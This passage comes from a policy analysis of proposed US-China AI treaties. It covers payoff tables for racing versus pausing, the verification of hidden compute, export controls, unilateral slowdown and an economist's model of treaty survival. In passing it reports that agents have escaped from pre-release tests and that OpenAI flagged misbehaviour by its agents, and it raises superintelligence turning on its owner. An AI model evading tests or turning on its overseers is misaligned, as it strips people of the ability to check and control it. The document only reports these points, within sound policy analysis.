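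Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any American government would agree to Plan A, because the parts that make it attractive to Beijing, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would have the opposite problem, because Beijing would see it as containment. He adds that verification can't help if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

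The payoff table gives a rough idea of when he is right. With an 80% chance of winning, the leader expects 8.4 from a race, minus the shared danger. An even split under a treaty is worth 6. The leader should therefore accept the tie only if it puts the danger at 2.4 or more. For other leads, the minimum is the leader's chance of winning minus 50%, multiplied by the gap between first and second prize, which is 8 here:

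| Leader's chance of winning a race | Danger at which it should accept a tie |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0.8 |
| 70% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 3.2 |

A leader with an 80% chance should reject Plan A at the original danger of 1, as Friedman expects, but should accept it if it comes to believe the danger is 3. The table also supports the case for parity, because a leader that is barely ahead gives up little by accepting a tie and needs much less persuading.

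A treaty could also set terms between a tie and a frozen ranking. At a danger of 1, the leader with an 80% chance should accept any treaty that leaves it with at least 67.5%. Friedman's dilemma is sharpest at the two extremes, and a treaty that let China catch up partway might suit both governments. But China would have to trust the United States to keep to those terms, which is the problem Powell describes.

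Kokotajlo, in effect, thinks the danger to the leader is high. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he cites the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a case in which the leading power restrained itself to get a deal, and he argues that the United States has a stronger reason to do so with AI. Nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on the country that owns them, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator at home. He thinks superintelligence could turn on its owner and could help a president become a dictator.

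A president who agreed with Friedman would still need a lot of help. Friedman points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money and the Senate has to consent to treaties. China is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

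### Whether China thinks it is losing

In the payoff table, a follower should accept a tie even if it sees no danger in AI, because a tie improves its odds. The AI Futures Project expects China to reason in much the same way. But a follower will only reason this way if it believes it is behind.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, questions this. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists areas where China leads, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and most metals. A confident, rising country might not think it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid defeat. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more, because the country falling behind generally wants one.

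That reply works if the two governments agree about who is falling behind, but they might not. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, then at a danger of 1 each expects 6.6 from a race, and neither will settle for a tie worth 6. Near parity makes it easier for both to be overconfident, because neither has clear evidence that it is losing. A large and obvious lead would at least show both governments who is behind.

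Friedman has a different doubt. The Communist Party treats technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, so Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry they control to a stronger one that foreigners inspect.

### Kill switches and hidden projects

Plan A holds both sides' new compute hostage, so both have to fear losing it about equally. They may not, even if they are level in AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the possibility that China's economy will depend less on AI chips than America's does. China could then gain by destroying everyone's new compute, whether or not anybody had cheated.

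The essay also compares the arrangement with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts would probably disagree about whether a rival is close to a dangerous advance in AI, and the scenario has no set procedure for resolving such a disagreement. When American regulators object to a Chinese discovery in 2031, the president and Xi Jinping argue by phone until Xi agrees to a ban. Kokotajlo answers that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present one, and that he would welcome a better procedure. Friedman worries more that a government afraid of losing its data centres in a false alarm may strike first.

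A country could also make secret advances using chips that inspectors never find, and between near equals, even a small advance can change who is ahead. Transparency makes this worse in one respect, because a hidden project could start from the best published methods instead of having to discover or steal them.

The AI Futures Project relies on the shortage of compute to keep such a project slow. The group calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid 1.5% of its chips and used them all to build the most dangerous military AI it could. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason the agreement has to achieve its purpose within about that time.

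The calculation depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs, and nobody knows that. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* finds the group's guesses plausible but became more nervous about covert projects after reading them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement describes a worse case, under a stricter version of the plan that would keep research secret but put Chinese and American researchers in each other's laboratories. If those researchers discovered a far more efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know how to do it. Either could then try it on a few hidden chips, and counting the chips in large data centres would no longer reveal the cheating.

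## The case that a lead should take the place of a treaty

Supporters of a long lead and supporters of near parity both want a treaty in the end. Other people think the United States would do better to keep its lead and not sign a treaty. Some of these people want to go as fast as possible and think a treaty would slow only the country that obeyed it. Others want to slow down and think the United States has enough chips to do so without China's help.

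### A treaty that only one side keeps

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue against signing a treaty. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies.

Supporters of relying on a lead instead of a treaty think China wants arms control for AI for two reasons. The first is that China intends to cheat and knows the United States mostly won't, because American law backs the treaties it signs. In their view, the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed the same rules. The second is that China knows it is behind in models and hardware, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down and it doesn't.

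On this view, the agreement would use up the lead that was supposed to enforce it, because the United States would stop, as the treaty requires, while China carried on in secret until it caught up. Dodge and Hochberg don't expect inspectors to notice in time or Washington to respond, though supporters of a long lead count on both.

They doubt the noticing because AI has so many uses. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a phishing email at noon and help design a protein in the evening, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. What countries really compete over is chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg say that inspections and ceilings don't suit any of these. (A footnote discloses that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote this part of the article, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of the authors.)

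Dodge and Hochberg doubt that governments would respond to violations, because other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and let it continue. They say the Soviet Union and later Russia also had a very poor record of compliance. They add that a country that cheats on a treaty keeps learning about the weapons it promised to give up, while a country that obeys stops learning about them.

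International bodies can also spread the technology they are meant to govern. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 offered other countries nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg expect something similar from the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. They argue that it would help the follower acquire technology while delaying the leader through regulation.

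They propose instead that the United States deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and talent, while developing its own AI as quickly as possible. China doesn't have to agree to any of that. They cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict controls could make it ten.

### What the administration objects to

President Trump makes a simpler argument. He said in September that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). David Sacks, his former AI czar, said the country is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Bessent makes a similar case, that the lead is a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

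These are reasons not to slow down while China keeps going, but not reasons to reject a treaty that slows both countries equally, since the United States would stay just as far ahead. Trump's view supports rejecting treaties only if one also assumes that China would cheat and get away with it.

The administration hasn't fully adopted that premise. It is holding talks with China, and its 2026 National Defense Strategy claims that a decent peace is possible on terms both countries can accept. Dodge and Hochberg criticise the strategy for making this claim "quite without substance".

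### How much depends on verification

The payoff table can show how likely cheating has to be before the leader should refuse to sign. Take the leader with an 80% chance of coming first. In a race it expects 8.4 minus the shared danger, and under a treaty that both sides keep it expects the full 8.4. Now suppose that if the follower cheats successfully, the leader's chance of coming first falls to 40%. The leader then expects 5.2 minus the danger, because one racing country is enough to create it. Signing is worthwhile if

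**chance of successful cheating < danger ÷ (danger + 3.2)**

That comes to about 24% if the danger is 1 and 48% if the danger is 3. Dodge and Hochberg in effect put the chance close to 100%, and at 100% no level of danger would justify signing. If inspections and a believable response brought the chance down to 10%, the leader should sign even if the danger is only 1.

Their argument is strong against an agreement that nobody can check or would enforce, but it doesn't show that every agreement must fail. Plan A's designers could accept most of it, since they put much of their effort into tracing chips and deterring cheating.

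Inspectors may not yet be able to do the job. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which wrote the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government, told Shapira that the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped does not yet exist. He thinks a formal treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it, but he expects Trump to deal directly with Xi after an AI disaster that kills people. If he is right, Dodge and Hochberg have a good argument against signing now, but Washington should also have the verification technology in development before such a disaster.

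Dodge and Hochberg's own policy is also hard to reconcile with their claim that compute can't be inspected. Export controls work only if officials know where the chips go. Dodge and Hochberg show how badly officials police the controls by citing a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations looking for restricted chips through cloud services. They treat these leaks as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty, but as a reason to enforce export controls more strictly. The two cases do differ, because American officials can stop a sale at home, whereas treaty inspectors would need access to China. Still, anyone who thinks chip tracking can improve enough to contain China should expect it to help a treaty too.

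Cheating could also do little harm under some agreements. Kumari reports that Amodei thinks a deal should either have strong verification or be limited enough that a breach wouldn't give one side an existential military advantage. A ban on AI assistance with biological weapons would probably meet the second condition. If China broke it, the United States would have lost little of its lead by obeying.

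Supporters of parity expect Beijing to refuse a treaty that keeps China in second place, while Dodge and Hochberg expect it to sign gladly because it has no intention of staying there. Both predictions could be right for different treaties. A country that is behind has good reason to sign if it expects weak inspections, but if it expects strict ones, it has reason to hold out for better terms. A Chinese government that argued hard over inspectors' access might therefore be a more promising partner than one that signed at once.

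If violations can't be detected, or governments lack the political will to act on them, the one-sided compliance argument weakens the claim that a lead makes an agreement easier to enforce. In those cases, a longer lead only takes longer to run out.

### Slowing down without China

Avi Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the opposite preference in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He assumes that slowing down is good for safety and asks whether the United States can do it without endangering its national security. He would slow only frontier research, for example by capping the compute that laboratories use for it, and let them keep deploying AI.

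A national limit avoids the central difficulty of a treaty, because American companies do have courts and regulators above them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* begins with the simplest design, a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models. Fist and colleagues would set a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer.

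Parrack first suggests that a laboratory might lose no time overall by slowing down. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. That seems plausible, though OpenAI's troubles show only that rushing causes setbacks, and a slower laboratory could have accidents too.

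### From chips to research and workers

His main argument is that the United States leads by only a few months in research but by several years in compute. He puts the compute advantage at about nine to one. Other estimates differ, but all of them are large. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%, a little over six to one, and 80,000 Hours gives roughly sixteen to one.

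More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and employ more AI systems as researchers. Doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the rate of progress, though, because some have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. This is close to a square root, so that four times the compute would give twice the speed. If the same rule held for smaller amounts of compute, the American laboratory could slow down a long way before it lost ground:

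| Share of its compute the American laboratory uses | Its research speed compared with the Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 1.4 times |
| 29% | the same |
| 10% | 0.6 times |

The second row corresponds to Parrack's suggestion that the United States could use, say, twice as much compute for research as China. Its lead would still grow, and it could use the rest of its compute for safety and security.

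Compute also runs finished models. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers, in the economy or the armed forces. Parrack says that would be enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker. The ratio could even rise. Call China's compute 1 and America's 9. If China spent half of its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, China would have 0.5 left for deployment and the United States 8.5, or 17 times as much. (That assumes American laboratories match China's research between them. If three of them each spent 0.5, the ratio would be 15.)

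Parrack's research estimate looks high for the recent past. A laboratory that worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would add nearly eleven months to its lead every year, yet ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only six to seven months behind in total. Either China benefits greatly from American work, or compute has so far raised research speed less than Parrack estimates.

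Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI takes over more of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers some support for this, based on the company's own measurements. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46%. But the success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, and OpenAI says humans are still central, so extra chips can't yet replace extra researchers in every kind of research task.

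The count of AI workers has a different weakness, because most of them could not do physical work. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an earlier version of the compute argument, estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth a lead of one to two years and concludes that safety rules cost too little to change who wins. But it also argues that China is most likely to dominate in applications. A less capable Chinese model that already runs drones, humanoid robots and missile targeting could matter more than a better American one that answers questions in a data centre.

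Chinese models may also need less compute for ordinary work. Kumari cites the measurement company Larridin, which found that some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at a fifth of the cost. If the whole saving came from using less compute, the nine-to-one ratio would shrink to less than two to one for those tasks. Lower compute use probably doesn't explain the whole saving, since prices also reflect profit margins. American companies can also run cheaper models.

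### Pooled compute, failed controls and a lost lead

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. The first is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. At his nine-to-one ratio of American to Chinese compute, an American laboratory would need a ninth of American compute to match a Chinese laboratory that had all of China's. If China pooled only half of its compute, the American laboratory would need an eighteenth. Pooling would therefore hurt the United States badly only if American compute were spread thinly over many companies, and the government might then have to let some of them work together.

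The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that what matters is how many chips China can concentrate on one training run, not how many it has in total. When the leading American runs used about 100,000 chips, CSIS thought China had enough to match them and possibly to keep pace up to several hundred thousand. But it expected a single frontier model to require millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder for China to gather. Pooling chips may therefore be a bigger threat now than later, provided the export controls hold.

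The second danger, that export controls fail, is more serious because everything else depends on the ratio. The controls seem to have some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American rules on renting foreign data centres to Chinese companies, after which Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips. But the same rules push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, and DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. On that schedule, a slowdown planned for two or three years looks much safer than one meant to last until 2040.

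The last danger is that the United States accidentally slows too much and China pulls ahead. Parrack's figures suggest it could recover. If an American laboratory fell three months behind and went back to 1.9 times the Chinese speed, it would draw level in a little over three months. However, his 1.9 figure applies when the two countries' models are equally capable. If China were ahead, it would have better AI researchers, which would shrink the American speed advantage.

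Theft could also erase the American lead overnight. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or copy research secrets, and says that laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state. He counts this as another reason to slow down, which would give laboratories time to improve their security.

### How far the United States can slow by itself

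ChinaTalk also concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute shortens a lead by less than one might expect. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that sixteen times the compute should give a lead of about 13 months before any copying. Sixteen times is four doublings, so halving American compute would shorten the lead by roughly three months. Parrack's figures imply that the loss would recur, because the laboratory would gain on China more slowly in every year that the limit lasted.

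ChinaTalk's other option is for laboratories to test finished models for longer before releasing them. If American laboratories waited an extra six months, Chinese ones would have six months' less new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. But ChinaTalk points out that this isn't really pacing, because the laboratories' internal models would keep improving. Agents have also already escaped from pre-release tests.

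The limit that Amodei described still applies. The United States can slow down for as long as it is willing to give up some of its lead, but in the long run it can go no slower than China. If China's pace is safe enough, the United States may not need a treaty to control its own models, but if even that pace is too fast, slowing down alone only postpones the need for an agreement.

It also leaves Chinese AI outside the limit. 80,000 Hours warns that people should expect whatever worries them about the most powerful American model to appear in a Chinese one about six months later. If American laboratories spend a year making a dangerous capability safe, nothing obliges a Chinese laboratory to take the same care when it develops that capability. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would probably take longer to develop it too, but they would still do so.

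Parrack's argument strengthens the case that a leader could enforce a treaty. A country with spare chips can respond to a violation by using them again, and a rival can't copy chips the way it can copy a model. But the same advantage makes the treaty less necessary to Washington. A government that believes it can safely slow down on its own has less reason to accept inspectors or make concessions to China.

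The United States might not slow down alone either. Qian argues that Washington's sense of danger doesn't follow the measured gap, because people keep finding other Chinese strengths to worry about, such as talent, electricity and data. Qian thinks none of these would matter much during a slowdown. On talent, for example, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. If officials discount evidence like that, "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down, however many chips the United States has.

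## How much response time a lead gives

The calculation of spare time in the case for a long lead assumed that a twelve-month lead gives twelve months to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, replaced that simplification with a model of how the follower catches up, and used it to study how long a treaty could survive. In this single-author working paper, Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and reports checking everything it produced.

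### Six months behind, twelve months to catch up

In the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, *d*, of the remaining gap, *G*. The follower therefore advances by *a* + *dG* a month. Once the leader halts, the follower slows as the gap closes.

Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower, six months behind, has been keeping pace. It must have been advancing by about 16.7 points a month. If 3.4 of those points came from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion, this is what happens after the leader halts:

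| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Follower's speed (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower needs twelve months to catch up, rather than the six it would have needed if all 16.7 points had come from its own research, because most of them came from copying.

The general formula is

**T = ln(1 + u) ÷ d, where u = dG ÷ a**

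T is the catch-up time in months, ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Here u is 13.3 ÷ 3.4, or about 3.9, and d is 0.133, so T is ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133, or 12 months. The more the follower was copying, the longer T is compared with the original lag.

Gan inferred the split between research and copying from the lag and the catch-up time borrowed from the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months. A twelve-month catch-up time implies that copying supplies about 80% of China's progress if the lag is six months, 94% if it is four and 58% if it is eight.

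A government can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing either diffusion or the follower's own research. In a fuller version of the model, where research speeds up as AI improves, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Gan uses lower diffusion to represent better security, and slower research to represent chip restrictions. Plan A's research transparency would presumably increase diffusion.

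### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down without stopping still produces advances for the follower to copy, so the follower catches up only if its own research moves faster than the leader. In the example, the leader could slow to 3.4 points a month, a fifth of its original speed, and still stay ahead.

The catch-up time would still shrink. Suppose the leader advances at half speed, 8.3 points a month. After six months the gap has fallen from 100 points to 66, and the follower would need 9.6 months to close it if the leader then halted. After a year the gap is 50 points and the catch-up time is 8.2 months. The gap eventually settles at 37 points, where the follower's research and copying together also add 8.3 points a month, and the catch-up time settles at 6.8 months.

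If the United States followed Amodei's plan and spent a year at half speed before signing a treaty, it would still be ahead, but it would have almost a third less time to respond to a violation.

### The price of deterrence

In the model, the response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. The main example assumes the restart time is zero. Inspectors have to find a hidden project within that window. How good they need to be depends on what each country could gain by cheating.

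In the treaty game, each country either pauses or secretly advances:

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other country doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other country advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the first example from Abraham and colleagues. The figures follow from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, which the two split equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 2.5 to each country, which is 90% of 3 (survival plus half of control) minus 0.2. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so every date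 below depends on assumed numbers.

A country that cheats without getting caught gains 0.7 compared with complying (3.2 instead of 2.5). If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and the two race, which leaves the cheat 1.5 worse off than complying (1.0 instead of 2.5). Cheating breaks even if the chance of getting caught in time is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. So inspectors can miss two out of three hidden projects and still deter a government that reasons this way.

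A longer window gives them more chances to find something. The model measures monitoring by the number of findings it would produce per month, on average, against a hidden project, and the rule for deterrence is

**monitoring must be at least temptation ÷ window**

The temptation is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383, where 2.2 is how much better a successful breakout is than a race, and 1.5 is how much better the treaty is than a race. With a 12-month window, inspectors need 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. With a six-month window, they need twice as many a month.

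Each government gains 1.5 from the treaty compared with racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. The example sets the cost to each country at 27 times the monitoring rate, so the rate can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. For monitoring at that rate to deter, the window must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the real window is shorter, the necessary inspections cost more than each country gains from the treaty.

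Deterring a breakout is a low standard of safety. If inspections were only just strong enough to deter one, a country that tried anyway would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10% with a 12-month window would take 0.19 findings a month and cost the two countries 5.2 each, more than three times what the treaty is worth to them. A government that couldn't tolerate even a small risk of defeat wouldn't sign on these terms.

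The game also assumes that every finding is public and true. Gan acknowledges that false alarms could make agreement harder. Even when inspections are good enough for a treaty to hold, racing remains a possible outcome, as in Abraham and colleagues' coordination game. The model therefore can't show that two governments would choose a treaty.

### A window that closes

The laboratories stop advancing during the pause, but their data centres keep growing. In the model, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research becomes twice as fast each year. A hidden project that starts after two years has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but its own research is four times as fast. Copying does not speed up, so the catch-up time falls by about half rather than three quarters.

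| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the treaty after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The treaty stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes 6.89 months and the treaty's value falls below 1.0, the value of a race. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay them.

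The follower is exactly as far behind at month 24 as it was on the first day, so anyone watching only the lead would see no change. A detection deadline written into the treaty at the start could also become useless, even if inspectors meet it. Suppose they must find violations within a year. If the follower breaks out in month 12 and inspectors find the project ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month earlier.

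Cheaper inspections and a faster response both help. The table gives the last month at which the treaty can hold:

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate restart | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | never | never | never |

At double the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, but they have only 12 even on the first day. At half the cost with an immediate restart, the treaty lasts for the whole period the model covers. The pause in the example is due to end after 36 months, and a project that started after month 31.8 wouldn't catch up before then. At the baseline cost, each month the leader needs to restart shortens the treaty by about four months. A government could therefore gain more from keeping a laboratory ready to restart than from adding a month to its lead.

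A treaty can also last longer if it requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research. In the model's simulations, this requirement lowers the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that reduction to the game raises the treaty's value from 2.5 to 2.6 and lets it last until month 25.5.

The results are much more sensitive to some inputs than to others. If AI took 36 months instead of 18 to get from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts in every field, the last date would barely move, from month 18.9 to 19.1. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last date would fall to month 10.9. The assumed danger of a race matters even more. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with ones from the AI Futures Project's scenario, where AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the treaty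 can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. It can't hold before month 6.1 because the leader would rather stay paused than restart. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the treaty lasts only about three days because a race is much less frightening.

### Compute that piles up

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, longer than the treaty survives in any of these cases. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026, raises a similar concern without using Gan's model. It compares the growing stock of compute to flammable material piling up inside a city while the city keeps a fire outside its gates.

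In Plan A, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI that improves itself) about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks if the treaty collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, ten times the compute makes research only about three times as fast, but that would still cut a year to less than four days by 2040.

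Compute grows fastest before 2034, though, according to the figures that Forethought quotes from the plan's supplement. From then until 2040 it grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every one to three years, whereas in Gan's example it doubles every six months. The response window would therefore shrink more slowly during Plan A's actual pause than in the example, but the pause would start with an enormous amount of compute already in place.

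Plan A relies on its kill switches to deal with this. Forethought leans towards having the countries ban new data centres and chip factories from the start, and letting AI advance slowly through better software. If research capacity stopped growing in Gan's model, the catch-up time would stay the same for as long as the pause lasted. The disadvantage is that software leaks, and a hidden project can use a better algorithm much more easily than it can get a million chips. Forethought also thinks that advancing through compute is probably safer, because it allows large models whose reasoning people can read. It would still begin with software, because a government can always build data centres later but would be very reluctant to tear them down.

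### A follower with more chips

Much of the twelve-month catch-up time comes from assuming that the follower does very little research of its own. In the fuller version of the model, the follower's research is 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level of capability. The leader could reach that speed with 1.7% of its own compute.

Gan also tries followers that are still six months behind but do more of their own research and less copying:

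| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month the treaty can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | none | 6.0 | never |
| 100% | none | 4.4 | never |

The follower in the bottom row trails by six months but has as much compute as the leader. It catches up in less than six months because its compute keeps growing while it works. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two countries will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and a treaty could start, but by Gan's formula the treaty would last only about five months.

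China probably belongs below the top row of this table. Parrack put American compute at about nine times China's. By the square-root rule, a country with a ninth of the compute does research a third as fast, which would make the treaty fail between month 2.5 and month 8. Parrack also compared individual laboratories and estimated that the American one would work 1.9 times as fast, which puts China at 53% of the American speed. In that case the treaty would last at most 2.5 months, if it could start at all. These comparisons are rough, because research also depends on people and data. But if China's research is anything like that fast, the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year to catch up looks too long.

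A lead of the same number of months gives much more protection when the follower has less compute. Gan calculates how far ahead the leader would have to be for a treaty to start if the follower copied nothing. The leader would need to be 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, and 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter. This supports Parrack's emphasis on compute and the case for export controls.

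### What a breakout has to achieve

All of these cases count the follower as successful as soon as it passes the paused leader, which may be too easy a test. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, so it continues at 13% of the leader's speed.

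A breakout like that is worth attempting only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for example to coerce or attack its rival before either country reaches the milestone. If only finishing first matters, the follower in the main example can't win by cheating, so the treaty would need to guard only against the leader.

When two countries start level, either would be ahead the moment it cheated. If merely being ahead counted as success, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how far ahead a cheating country would have to get for its lead to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, the treaty can't start. If it takes 12 months, the treaty lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

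The last figure is better than the 18.9 months for unequal countries, but this is not in itself evidence for parity because the two figures are based on different standards. The equal country has to get 18 months ahead of its rival, while the follower in the main example only has to overtake the leader.

The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, even though the leader's compute is growing too. When Gan lets that window shrink, the leader's breakout, rather than the follower's cheating, sets the last date, which falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4. Two equal countries have the same last date when 12 months of progress is decisive, so in this case the lead doesn't extend the treaty at all.

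Even this may overstate the benefit of a lead, because the 12 months counts only the progress the leader makes after it cheats. Suppose instead that a country becomes dominant when its total lead reaches 12 months. A leader that is already six months ahead would have to gain only six more, and a six-month window is too short for a treaty at the baseline cost. A follower that starts six months behind would have to gain eighteen. Each extra month of lead would therefore give the leader more time to respond if the follower cheats, but give the follower a month less to respond if the leader cheats.

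### A stronger leader and a more tempted follower

The main example assumes that the two countries would share control equally after a race. A leader would probably win more than half. Gan tries several shares, leaving the catch-up time alone:

| Leader's share of control after a race | Window needed (months) | Last month the treaty can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5.4 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 18.9 |
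| 55% | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 11.2 | 2.9 |

The treaty loses 16 months when the leader's share rises from 50% to 60%, because the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. At a 40% share, the treaty is worth 2.14 to the follower and a race is worth 0.76, so cooperating gains it 1.38, down from 1.5. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2, because the follower would win everything. Cheating therefore offers it 1.06 more than complying, up from 0.7. Inspectors now need a 43% chance of catching it, and the follower is willing to pay less for them.

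This quantifies the complaint that a treaty would leave the weaker side permanently in second place. A longer lead gives the leader more time to respond, but if it also improves the leader's odds in a race, it makes the follower more eager to cheat. The model doesn't link these opposing effects, so it can't be used to determine whether a longer lead makes a treaty last longer overall.

Better terms for the follower could offset its temptation to break the treaty. In the model, the follower gets the same share of control under the treaty as it would after a race. Suppose the treaty instead gave each country half, although the leader would have won 60% in a race. Gan doesn't calculate this case, but putting those shares into the same formulas moves the last date from month 2.9 to about month 17. The leader would give up some of the advantage it expected from its lead in return for more than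 a year of extra compliance. Its gain would fall from 1.62 to 1.26, but it would still have a reason to sign.

### Why easy exit can help

Some proposals would make cheating physically difficult instead of relying on a quick response. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies AI chips with an added security processor, which could show other countries what a chip had been doing or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules.

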